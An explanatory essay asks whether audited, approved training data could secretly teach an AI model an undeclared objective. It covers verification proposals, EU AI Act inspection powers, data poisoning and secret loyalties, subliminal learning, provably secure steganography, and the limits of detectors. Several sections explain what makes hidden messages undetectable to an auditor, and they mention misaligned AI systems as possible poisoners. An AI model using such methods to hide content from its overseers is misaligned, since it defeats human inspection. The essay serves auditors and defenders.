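# Could approved AI training data secretly carry an unapproved training objective?

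## What approved training data is and what could be hidden in it

Approved training data is the material a developer uses to train an AI model, once an outside auditor has inspected and accepted it. The developer declares what went into the model, and the auditor checks that declaration. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on such inspections, and European law provides for some. But a dataset and the program that trains on it might both pass inspection and still leave the model with a hidden objective, meaning something that training teaches the model to do but the declaration leaves out.

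### How training turns data into a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe that uses them to predict text. Training adjusts the weights. Suppose a developer wants to build a tutoring assistant for schoolchildren and declares a dataset of one million question-and-answer pairs. One pair asks why ice floats and answers that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid. The training program gives the model the question and compares the model's predictions, word by word, with the declared answer. It measures the mismatch with a number called the loss, which is higher when the model gave the words of the declared answer a lower probability.

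The program works through the pairs in small groups, or batches. For each batch it calculates the gradient, the direction and size of the change to the weights that the batch calls for, and then takes a small step:

new weights = old weights − η × g(old weights, batch)

Here g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. (The minus sign is there because mathematicians define the gradient as pointing uphill, towards a higher loss.)

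The data affect the weights only through g. Training on a pair that reads as harmless school science changes billions of weights, and nobody can see those changes by reading the pair. The changes also depend on the old weights, so the same pair can affect two models differently. If a hundred thousand of the answers share a slight habit of wording, the changes from that habit add up, while those from accidental differences between the answers mostly cancel.

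With batches of a hundred pairs, one pass through the tutoring dataset takes ten thousand steps. During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the order of the data and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting weights. A tutoring assistant would normally start from the weights of an existing general-purpose model, so a full declaration has to cover those as well. A second run with the same starting weights, data, code and seed should end up with nearly the same weights as the first, with small differences due to how chips round numbers. Proof-of-training-data schemes rely on this reproducibility.

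### What an auditor approves

Approving the data means the auditor has inspected all or a sample of the declared dataset and found nothing that conflicts with its stated purpose. Approving the code means the auditor has examined the training program and found that, as declared, it trains the model only to predict the declared answers. Neither approval covers the weights that training produces.

One person reading a million training pairs at thirty seconds each would need about four working years, so most auditors would read a sample and leave the rest to software.

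Research on international agreements gives the fullest accounts of who the auditor might be. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security. The Prover can be a company or a whole state, and the Verifier a government body or a third party. By "code" they mean mainly the model's architecture, the algorithm that updates the weights and the settings of the run. Their hypothetical rules include limiting the use of weapons data in training large models and requiring that the data for a model's final tuning promote norms such as truthfulness. Checking such rules requires some access to the data, but the Verifier need not read it. Because training data is a valuable secret, Baker, Kulp and colleagues would prefer technology that runs agreed tests on the data without disclosing it.

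Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe another check in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier re-runs part of a declared job in a data center that all parties trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about data-center computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

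These proposals are meant for very large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and tuning a model on a million tutoring pairs would take far less. An auditor under such an agreement would probably see the tutoring pairs, if at all, as a small part of a much larger declaration.

The auditor can also work inside the company. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers how AI companies might protect themselves against secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves some person's interests. The possible culprits it covers are outside hackers, insiders and misaligned AI systems. In these cases, the company may make its declaration sincerely, and the dishonest party is whoever supplied some of the pairs.

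### What the EU's AI Act lets an auditor see

The closest thing to an auditor's right of inspection in current law is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, some of which must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the developer's technical documentation and, "where relevant, and limited to what is necessary", gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the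 request. If the system fails because of its training data, the developer must retrain it before applying again.

So under this procedure, the body gets access to the data well before it gets access to the weights. It checks the data for quality, and nothing in the annex directs it to search for hidden content.

The procedure is also not yet used to check compliance with the act's main requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act, keeping the wording of Annex VII but postponing the high-risk duties that the procedure checks. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the act's Annex III, such as biometrics and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU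 safety rules, such as radio equipment and cableways.

Even then, few developers of educational software will need a notified body to assess it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, only biometric systems can require this among the Annex III uses. Developers of the other systems do their own assessments, although the Commission can extend the outside procedure to them. A tutoring system may not even count as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tutoring systems that give pupils personalised feedback from the high-risk category, but include systems that grade work towards a final mark and a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help a teacher decide grades.

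If the tutoring developer did add grading, a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, could demand the training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, it could see the source code only if it made a reasoned request, needed the code to judge conformity, and had found checks based on the data and documents insufficient or exhausted them. The auditor in the tutoring example therefore has better access than most real auditors would, since it sees all million pairs and the whole training program from the start. If a hidden objective could get past this auditor, it could get past one with less access.

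### A message, a lesson or another computation

"Hidden in the data" can mean several different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

A message is content that some program or person reads. Whoever wrote the tutoring answers could hide one by choosing between equally good phrasings according to a secret code. Someone with the key could then recover the text, while other readers would see only explanations of ice and fractions. Hiding the existence of a message in ordinary-looking material is called steganography, and there are exact mathematical definitions of when it is secure. The message's instructions could shape the tutor only if something decoded them and acted on them, and the approved training program contains no decoder. The intended reader may have nothing to do with the training run. For example, if the auditor let the dataset leave the country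 with stolen secrets inside, that would be a serious security breach, but the tutor could still turn out exactly as declared.

Nobody has to decode a lesson hidden in training data, because the model absorbs it through ordinary training. A crude lesson is easy to spot. For example, the answers in a tutor's training data might recommend the same publisher's textbooks whenever a pupil asks for further reading, and the trained tutor then does the same. The troubling kind would be a pattern spread so thinly, or so unlike the behaviour it produces, that no inspector would connect the two. The best-known candidate is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention the trait. Forethought proposes that researchers test whether innocuous-seeming data could teach a model a sophisticated secret loyalty, but its note does not report that anyone has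 done so.

Approved data could also supply inputs for a second, hidden computation. Training consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the dataset supplies some of the numbers. If the declared job, run exactly as declared, also did useful work for a second job, the auditor would have approved both while knowing about only one. The second job might produce another model or the answer to an unrelated problem. Testing the tutor might not reveal it, because the concern is what the chips compute, and the tutor itself could be entirely ordinary.

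Only the lesson puts a hidden objective into the declared model through its approved data alone. A message also needs a decoder, and another computation may not change the declared model at all.

### Undeclared data

Suppose instead that the developer trains on the million approved pairs and on fifty thousand others that it never shows to anyone. The tutor may well acquire an unapproved objective, but the approved data did not carry it. The developer's declaration was false because it left out the other pairs. The remedies are tamper-proof records and an accounting of what the chips did, since reading the million pairs more closely would not help.

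Research on verification treats violations in declared activity and undeclared activity as separate problems. Baker and colleagues divide the auditor's task into checking that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Forethought makes a similar distinction for training data within an AI company. In its "Plan A", the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, which should stop an attacker from adding untracked data. In "Plan B", there is no such record, so the defenders have to rely on audits of the finished model. A training objective hidden in innocent-looking data matters most under Plan A, because an attacker who can't use untracked data has to get the material past people who can inspect it.

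Small amounts of undeclared data are hard to rule out. Baker and colleagues say that verifying a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data would be within the scope of their methods, but verifying a rule about 100% of it might not be, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing. Fifty thousand extra pairs would be under 5% of the tutor's data and a tiny fraction of a frontier model's.

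Data forging, which means presenting one batch of data as the source of a gradient that another batch produced, is a borderline case. If the developer trained on secret material but claims to have used the tutoring pairs, the declaration is false. If the developer did train on the tutoring pairs, and they changed the weights the way the secret material would have, then the approved data carried a hidden objective.

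### The argument to test

The worry about approved data can be set out as four premises:

1. Data can carry something while looking innocent.
2. Ordinary training will absorb it without a decoding key.
3. Approving the data and the code leaves no other way in.
4. Later checks on the training run and on the finished model miss it.

The worry depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. If 1 fails, the auditor finds the material and rejects the dataset. If 2 fails, the material may be present but has no effect on the model, like a message with no decoder. If 4 fails, the model acquires the objective but somebody later finds it.

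There is some tension between 1 and 2, because training can only learn from regularities in the data, and the auditor has the same data. But the training program also works with the weights of one particular model, and a regularity may affect only those weights or closely related ones. The auditor also has to know which regularities matter, and a million tutoring answers will contain many innocent ones, such as a house style, favourite examples and a usual length. Much of the dispute is about whether finding a hidden lesson is harder than learning it. A proof that nobody can detect hidden messages does not settle this, because it does not show whether training would learn from them.

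Premise 4 depends on the type of check. Re-running the tutor's training on the declared pairs would catch a false declaration, but if the lesson is in the pairs, the tutor will learn it again from the re-run, which leaves only tests of the finished model. In a note it labels rough, Forethought says that audits of only a model's outward behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but that this could change as models get better at hiding things. If so, premise 4 is weak now and may become stronger.

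Premise 3 differs in that it favours the auditor. If it is true, anything unapproved has to come in through the data or the code, so a good enough inspection of both would keep it out. But an objective might also enter through the starting weights or the random choices that the seed fixes, in which case inspecting the data and the code would not be enough, even if every one of the million pairs were clean.

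## What provably secure steganography proves

Premise 1 is that data can carry something while looking innocent. Cryptographers have proved this for hidden messages, under stated conditions. The proofs grew out of a puzzle about prison mail. How much they establish depends on what "looking innocent" means.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, who will put them both in solitary confinement if anything looks like a code. Encryption doesn't help, because a page of scrambled text would give them away even if the warden couldn't read it. They need a letter about the food or the weather that contains the plan without making the warden suspicious. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) point out in *Provably Secure Steganography* that postal censors had the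 warden's problem in the Second World War. They crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they carried a message.

In the tutoring example, the auditor is the warden and the million question-and-answer pairs are the letter. Alice is the developer, or an insider who supplied some of the answers. Bob is anyone who later gets a copy of the dataset and knows how to read the hidden message.

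The auditor may not be able to identify any one answer as carrying a message, because an innocent author might have written any of them. But some wordings may turn up too often or too rarely. The theory therefore starts from the cover distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible piece of innocent material of a given kind. For the question about ice, the usual explanations have high probabilities and odd ones have tiny probabilities. Answers that carry a message have their own distribution, and the closer it is to the cover distribution, the better the message is hidden.

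### Two definitions of security

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring the gap between the two distributions by their relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, build on this definition. If C(x) is the probability that innocent material takes the form x, and S(x) is the probability that message-carrying material does, then

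D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x) / S(x))

where the sum runs over every possible x. D comes out in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A scheme is ε-secure if D is less than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero. The definition puts no limit on the auditor's computing power or ingenuity.

Hopper and colleagues proposed the other standard definition, which is based on a game. A tester may examine as much innocent material as it likes. It then chooses some messages, receives either text that hides them or innocent text of the same length, and must tell which it received. The scheme is secure if no efficient tester does noticeably better than guessing. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, and its advantage over guessing must shrink faster than the inverse of every such power as the key gets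 longer. Because the tester picks the messages, the guarantee holds even against an auditor who has correctly guessed what the developer wants to hide.

Cachin's definition is stricter, because it covers even tests that would take longer than the age of the universe. It is also harder to satisfy perfectly, since even in the simplest case the two parties need a truly random key as long as the message. Under the definition from Hopper and colleagues, a short key is enough, but they show that secure steganography of this kind exists if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If one-way functions did not exist, an auditor could rule out this kind of steganography, but most modern encryption would also be insecure.

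### What Cachin's bound means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor never accuses an innocent developer. This auditor has to accept every text that an innocent author could produce. Call β the probability that a message-carrying text gets accepted as well. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and applying this rule to the formula for D gives

D(C‖S) ≥ log₂(1/β), and therefore β ≥ 2^(−D) > 2^(−ε)

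For ε = 0.01 bits, β is at least 0.993, so at least 993 in every 1,000 message-carrying texts will get past this auditor, whatever test it uses. Even an auditor willing to accuse 5% of innocent developers would catch no more than about 8% of the guilty ones.

Relative entropy adds up over independent items, though. If each of 1,000 independent texts leaks 0.01 bits, the collection leaks 10 bits, and the guaranteed minimum miss rate falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.001. The real miss rate may be much higher, since an auditor can only get near the minimum by knowing which differences to look for, but the developer no longer has a mathematical guarantee that it will be. Over a million tutoring pairs, the leakage would be 10,000 bits and the minimum would be effectively zero. To keep the minimum at 0.993 for the whole dataset, each pair could leak no more than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

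Schemes that sound very secure can fail this standard. In *SparSamp*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured an older scheme whose output differed from ordinary output by an average of about 0.00018 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). If the tutoring answers average a hundred tokens each, the difference adds up to about 18,000 bits over the dataset.

If ε = 0, the sum is zero for any number of items, so an auditor with a million answers is no better off than one with a single answer. Perfect security therefore matters much more for a training dataset than for one letter.

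### How much ordinary text can hide

A message can be hidden only in choices that an innocent author could have made differently. Entropy measures how much choice there is. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and an outcome known in advance has none. In the sentence "Ice floats because it is less dense than water", the word after "less dense" will almost certainly be "than", so it can carry very little of a hidden message. The first word has many plausible alternatives, so it can carry more.

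An undetectable scheme has to use each wording exactly as often as innocent authors do, so on average it cannot hide more bits in a text than the text has bits of entropy. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a perfectly secure scheme can approach this limit as the texts get longer, at least for sources where the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones.

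The limit varies a lot between language models. Wang and colleagues measured 6 bits of entropy per token in GPT-2's output when the 2019 model sampled from its full vocabulary. Newer models tuned to answer questions are more predictable. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) reports between 0.7 and 2.1 bits per token for three models of roughly seven billion parameters, tested on question answering.

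Entropy limits the length of a hidden message, but a large dataset can still hide a long one. At one bit per token, a hundred-token tutoring answer could hide about a hundred bits. A million such answers could hide a hundred million bits, or about 12 megabytes, enough for some two million words of plain text.

Some material has too little entropy to hide a message. The general result of Hopper and colleagues requires that no possible next block of text has a probability of one half or more, though the blocks can be as long as needed. A dataset of multiplication facts in a fixed format would never meet that condition, because each question has one acceptable answer. An auditor who imposes a rigid format therefore reduces the room for hidden messages without having to detect any, but a tutor trained only on such answers would not explain much.

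### Why generative models made the theory practical

For about two decades the theory had few practical uses, because nobody could write down the cover distribution of real letters or photographs. Hopper and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a perfect source of innocent samples that can be rewound to produce a fresh continuation of the same text. They call this source "the weakest point" of their constructions. They note that a human source may be unable to produce independent versions of the same passage, and that a real warden would exploit this.

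A language model is very nearly the source they assumed. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. Ordinary generation then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the same probabilities, so a designer can aim for a steganographic scheme that produces each text with exactly the same probability as ordinary generation would.

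This changes the meaning of "innocent". As Wang and colleagues say, schemes of this type aim to be indistinguishable from a model's regular output, not from human writing. People may still recognise the text as machine-written, but nobody can tell whether its words were picked at random or to encode a message.

### What three schemes guarantee

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it links the encrypted message to the text by a coupling. Once encrypted, a message looks like a series of coin flips. A coupling links two random quantities without changing the probabilities of either one taken alone. The auditor sees only the text, whose probabilities are unchanged. Someone with the key also knows how the text and message are linked, and can work back from the text to the message.

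A second theorem shows that, of all perfectly secure schemes, those that use a minimum-entropy coupling, the tightest link possible, convey the most information. Computing this coupling exactly is computationally intractable, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use an approximation that conveys somewhat less information but is just as secure. In their tests on GPT-2 text and machine-generated speech and images, the measured divergence never exceeded the computer's rounding error. They suggest that statistical detection may have "little value" within Cachin's model.

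However, the method is slow and its decoding can fail, as *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) also notes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found fewer than one wrong bit in a million at their chosen setting, but when Pang and Bai ran the method on a Mistral model, it recovered only 88% of the bits correctly.

SparSamp, the scheme of Wang and colleagues, also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and it barely slows generation. On GPT-2 it used 97% of the available entropy. Its security proof is of the same type as Hopper's. SparSamp gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long series of random-looking numbers, and its output is as hard to detect as those numbers are to tell from truly random ones. Wang and colleagues also trained three neural-network detectors on 10,000 pairs of texts,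 where one text in each pair carried a message, and the detectors had error rates between 49.6% and 50.1%, about what guessing would give.

Both methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release. Pang and Bai's scheme needs only a service that returns text and lets the user set the seed. It requests several samples for each token and chooses among them, and 16 or fewer can be enough. With the Mistral model, it hid 0.9 bits per token, about 91% of the available entropy. The output still has to match the cover distribution, which is the model's own, but neither party needs to see the probabilities.

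| Scheme | Guarantee | What sender and receiver share | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | No test of any kind can detect the message, if the encrypted message is truly random | A private key and the exact cover distribution | Full probabilities |
| Wang and colleagues | No efficient test can, if the pseudorandom generator is sound | A key, the same model and the same starting text | Full probabilities |
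| Pang and Bai | No efficient test can, if the pseudorandom generator is sound | A key, the same model service and the same preceding text | Samples only, with a seed the user sets |

All three guarantees are conditional and were developed with private correspondence in mind. A training dataset meets some of the conditions more easily than a letter does.

### A key the auditor does not have

The developer and the intended reader must share a secret key, which they can agree on long before the audit. The key does not have to appear in the dataset or the training code, so an auditor can approve every line of both without seeing it.

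The sender and receiver do not always need a prior agreement. Backes and Cachin's *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* formalizes public-key steganography, in which the sender uses a key that the receiver has published and only the receiver can read the hidden message. An insider at the developer could then send a message to someone they had never been in contact with, so the need for a key is not much of an obstacle if the reader is a person.

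### An exactly known cover distribution

Whether anyone knows the cover distribution depends on what the developer says the data is. If the developer declares that a particular open model wrote the tutoring answers with particular settings, anyone can calculate the distribution. That almost automatically satisfies the assumption that was hardest to meet for letters and photographs. The developer also chooses the model and settings, which gives it some control over how large a message the answers can hide.

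If the developer says that teachers wrote the answers, nobody knows the exact distribution that the answers should follow. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the distribution of innocent content is known, but accept that this is often unrealistic. Even good generative models struggle to reproduce complicated distributions, and what counts as normal shifts over time. A developer could have a model write message-carrying answers and pass them off as the work of teachers, but the proofs would not protect it from an auditor who noticed that the answers don't read like teachers' writing. However, the auditor doesn't know exactly how innocent teachers write either.

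There are also results for a sender who can collect innocent examples and knows nothing else about them except how much entropy they have. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, call this the black-box setting and prove a lower bound on its cost. To hide w bits in each document, the sender needs at least about

0.18 × 2^w

innocent samples per document, when the scheme is close to perfectly secure and reliable. The reason is that a sender who doesn't understand the source can't safely invent a document, since it might be one that no innocent author would write. It has to keep collecting real ones until it happens on one that fits the message. For 10 bits per document the bound is about 190 samples, for 20 bits about 190,000, and for 30 bits nearly 200 million.

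For the tutoring data, this rules out hiding a hundred bits in each teacher-written answer if the developer can only ask for whole answers. Smaller amounts are still practical. Dedić and colleagues also describe a scheme that needs about 2^w samples to hide w bits in an answer, so hiding one bit takes about two drafts of each answer. Over a million answers, that adds up to 125 kilobytes, enough for many passwords or a long report.

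The bound limits the sender's efficiency but doesn't give the auditor a test. Dedić and colleagues prove their scheme secure even against an adversary who knows more about the source than the sender does. They conclude that any large improvement in efficiency has to come from assumptions about the source. Knowing a language model's probabilities justifies very strong assumptions, which is why the newer schemes can efficiently use nearly all of the entropy.

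### Sound randomness

The proofs for SparSamp and for Pang and Bai's scheme assume that the pseudorandom numbers are indistinguishable from truly random ones. The numbers produced by commonly used text-generation software may not meet this requirement. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who has only the finished text and a copy of the model can often work out the seed used to generate the text.

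The researchers used ordinary software with 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion, and searched for the seed that would have led the model to pick the tokens in the text. When they knew the prompt, they recovered the right seed for 84.5% of 750 texts, in 34 seconds on average with a single chip. The success rate was 97% for English news stories and 57% for computer code, where the model often has only one plausible next token and the text therefore contains little evidence about the seed. They also tried without the prompt, at settings that favour varied text. Given 600 to 800 tokens, they recovered every seed for most combinations of model and kind of text, and each search took about 12 seconds. When they made the model choose its most likely words nearly every time, they recovered no seeds.

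Several provably secure schemes, including SparSamp, use the seed as the shared secret. For some of them, it is unclear whether the proof covers an adversary who knows the prompt. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that keeping the prompt secret probably does nothing to protect the seed. If a developer hid messages in the tutoring answers with an off-the-shelf 32-bit seed, an auditor could try every possible seed in less than a minute.

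These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume a key too long to search. Each extra bit doubles the work. At the speed Mächtle and colleagues report, one chip would need about 1,600 years to try every 64-bit seed, and no amount of hardware could try every 128-bit seed. The generator must also be cryptographically secure, because a weak one may have a shortcut for recovering its seed. A competent developer can easily meet both requirements, so this kind of search would catch careless senders. The results also show that a proof about a scheme does not automatically cover the software that implements it.

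Mächtle and colleagues also describe how to send messages using seed recovery. The sender puts the message in the seed and generates text with unmodified software, and the receiver then recovers the seed. The researchers argue that this channel satisfies the condition for perfect security by construction, because any seed makes the model produce a legitimate sample of its own output. The channel carries only 32 bits per text. An auditor could also recover the seed, but every sampled text has one, and an encrypted message looks like a random seed.

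For synthetic data, the auditor could remove anything hidden without having to detect it, by picking the seeds itself and having the declared model write the answers again. Hopper and colleagues concede that a warden who may replace every message with a fresh innocent one destroys whatever was hidden, so their results on interfering wardens only cover limited changes. Replacing every letter would end Alice and Bob's correspondence, but a million new answers from the same model might serve a tutoring company just as well as the originals.

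### A receiver who decodes

All of these schemes need a reader who has the key, and in the model-based schemes the reader must also reproduce the model's calculations. The text generally has to arrive unaltered. Even then, decoding can fail because the same letters sometimes split into tokens in more than one way. Wang and colleagues found this ambiguity in between 0.7% and 3.8% of the texts they generated, depending on the model, with each text hiding 64 bits. There are ways to correct for it, but an auditor who had all the answers paraphrased would disrupt the hidden messages much more. It is uncertain how much paraphrasing is enough. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists theoretical bounds for paraphrasing among its open problems, along with bounds on how much anyone can hide in natural language.

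A person outside the company who obtains a copy of the tutoring dataset can meet all of these conditions. But the approved training program contains no decoder, so training would have to build one inside the tutor by accident, and the tutor would also need to get the key from somewhere. UK AISI doubts that a network could learn even to hide messages with cryptographically strong steganography, because the usual methods need longer chains of calculation than a language model performs internally. It also questions whether training would reward a model for learning these methods. Decoding repeats much of the sender's calculation, so it would probably be about as hard to learn.

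Premise 1 therefore holds for messages. A developer that has a long key and a good random-number generator, and has declared a model as the source of its data, could fill the tutoring dataset with text that no feasible inspection could distinguish from innocent output. But the theorems do not establish what a model would learn from such text.

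## What inspecting the data can detect

An auditor without the key can look for hidden messages by testing whether the material differs statistically from innocent material. This testing, called steganalysis, cannot work against a perfectly secure scheme, because there is no difference to find. But many hiding methods are imperfect, and an auditor will also want to find other things, such as a crude lesson or disguised scientific data.

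### False alarms and misses

*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) treats steganalysis as a test between two hypotheses, that an item is innocent or that it carries a hidden message. A detector gives the item a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. An alarm over an innocent item is a false alarm, and a message-carrying item that raises no alarm is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so judging a detector requires both error rates. Filler uses the average of the two at the threshold where it is lowest, and an average of 50% is no better than guessing.

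When hidden content is rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the tutoring answers that carry a message and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| Answers with a message, out of a million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

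Researchers often test detectors on collections like the one in the top row, where half the items carry a message. An auditor's dataset may be more like the bottom row. For half the alarms to be correct there, the detector must flag no more than about one in 10,500 of the answers that carry no message. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that screens text for hidden messages, citing Axelsson's 2000 work on alarms in computer intrusion detection. The auditor could not tell correct alarms from false ones by reading the flagged answers, because a reader can't see a well-hidden message.

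If the auditor only has to accept or reject the whole dataset, it can count the alarms instead of investigating each one. An innocent dataset would give about 10,000 alarms, with a typical chance variation of 100. If 1,000 answers carried messages, the expected total would be 10,940, which is far too high to be chance. But this test works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate for this kind of writing could be anywhere between 0.9% and 1.1%, an innocent dataset might give anything from 9,000 to 11,000 alarms, so a count of 10,940 would not show that any answers carried messages.

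### The square root law

Counting works because small deviations add up over a large dataset. Andrew Ker, Tomáš Filler, Jessica Fridrich and others worked out a square root law for hiding messages with an imperfect method. At a given risk of detection, the amount someone can hide grows only with the square root of the amount of material. With 100 times as much material, they can hide only about 10 times as much, so the amount hidden per item must fall to about a tenth to keep the risk the same.

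Filler's simplest proof deals with a series of two-way choices. Suppose that wherever either phrase would do, the teachers who write the tutoring answers put "for example" 60% of the time and "for instance" 40%. An insider overwrites some of these choices with the bits of an encrypted message. Encrypted bits are half ones and half zeros, so the overwritten choices split evenly between the two phrases. An auditor who knows the teachers' habits counts how often "for example" appears:

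| Choices in the dataset | Share overwritten | Choices overwritten | Expected drop in "for example" | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 490 |

In the small dataset, the drop is about twice the chance variation, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If the insider overwrites the same share of the large dataset, the drop is twenty times the chance variation and the auditor can be certain. To bring the risk of detection back to what it was in the small dataset, the insider has to cut the share to 1%, which still overwrites ten times as many choices.

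The relative entropy D, which measures how far the altered material departs from innocent material, shows where the square root comes from. When the overwritten share is small, Filler's calculation gives

D ≈ 0.72 × n × β² × (p − q)² / (p(1 − p)) bits

Here n is the number of choices, β the share overwritten, p the teachers' rate of "for example" and q the rate among overwritten choices. D is proportional to nβ², so if n rises a hundredfold, a tenfold cut in β keeps D the same. Filler proves that if β falls more slowly than 1/√n, an auditor with enough data can make both error rates arbitrarily small. If β falls faster, D shrinks towards zero. Efficient coding lets the insider hide somewhat more, in proportion to √n × log n, but this amount still grows much more slowly than the dataset.

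The law also holds up in more complex cases. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves it for material in which each element depends on the one before, as long as the hiding method alters each element independently. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* argues that it should also apply within a single object, such as one image, and tests this with three real hiding methods. Filler reports that, for one method of hiding data in JPEG images, the amount hidden at two fixed levels of detector error grew as image size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, close to the 0.5 that the law predicts.

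Some theorists don't accept the law as a general rule. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results with "a pinch of salt", because in some other models of steganography the amount of information that can be hidden grows in proportion to the amount of material. It attributes the difference to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

Perfect schemes are exempt because they leave no deviation to add up. If the insider first converted the message into choices that split 60 to 40, p would equal q, and D would be zero for any n. The average count of "for example" would stay the same however many choices the insider overwrote. With a hundred times more data, the insider could then hide a message a hundred times longer, up to the limit set by the entropy of the text.

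Whether the law helps the tutoring auditor therefore depends on where the answers came from. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) points out that all practical schemes for digital media such as photographs are imperfect, because nobody knows the exact statistics of such media. An insider who edits teachers' sentences without knowing exactly how teachers write also has an imperfect scheme. But the law helps little if the declared author is a language model or the insider picks between teachers' genuine drafts, because the insider can then use a perfect or nearly perfect scheme.

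### Detectors on familiar and unfamiliar images

Theorems about auditors often assume that the auditor knows what innocent material looks like. Real detectors have to learn this from examples. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent test of how well they do, is on images. It tested eight detectors against twelve hiding methods, seven of which hid a picture inside another picture and five of which hid text. The tests used two collections of photographs and realistic harmful content, such as hateful memes and malicious instructions for AI systems.

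Each detector's F1 score combines false alarms and misses into one number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 for one that catches almost nothing. The best two detectors were nearly perfect when the training and test images came from the same collection and used the same hiding method. On the larger collection, they averaged 0.996 and 0.997 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text. An older detector based on hand-designed statistics averaged only 0.80 for pictures and 0.58 for text. The best detectors also caught methods whose changes were almost invisible, so hidden data may still be easy to detect in an image that looks untouched.

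Half of the test images had hidden content, which makes the detectors look better than they would on data where such images are rare. If the errors behind a score of 0.997 were split evenly between images with and without hidden content, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of those without it. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a million images of which only 100 had hidden content.

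Scores often fell sharply when the test images differed from the training images. For one hiding method, a top detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the photographs came from the other collection. At that score, it detected at most about 3% of the images it should have. Unfamiliar hiding methods caused similar failures. A detector that scored 0.98 on the method it was trained on scored 0.01 on two others. When detectors trained on hidden pictures were tested on hidden text, or the reverse, average scores were between 0.10 and 0.30. However, two of the methods left traces that most of the neural-network detectors recognised in either collection.

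Detection takes little computing power. Training a detector took half an hour or less, and it could then screen a million images in 25 minutes, at 1.5 milliseconds each. Sun and colleagues conclude that the defender's main difficulty is getting representative examples to train on. An auditor can generate examples with every published method, but a developer with something to hide can invent a new method. Using several detectors together would cover more methods, though Sun and colleagues expect it would not solve the problem of unseen ones.

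### Detectors on text

Text has no comparable benchmark. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them, and criticizes studies for using different datasets, language models and detectors. Much of the test material is old. Of the 60 detection methods, 46 used a 2009 collection of tweets and 43 used a film-review dataset published in 2011.

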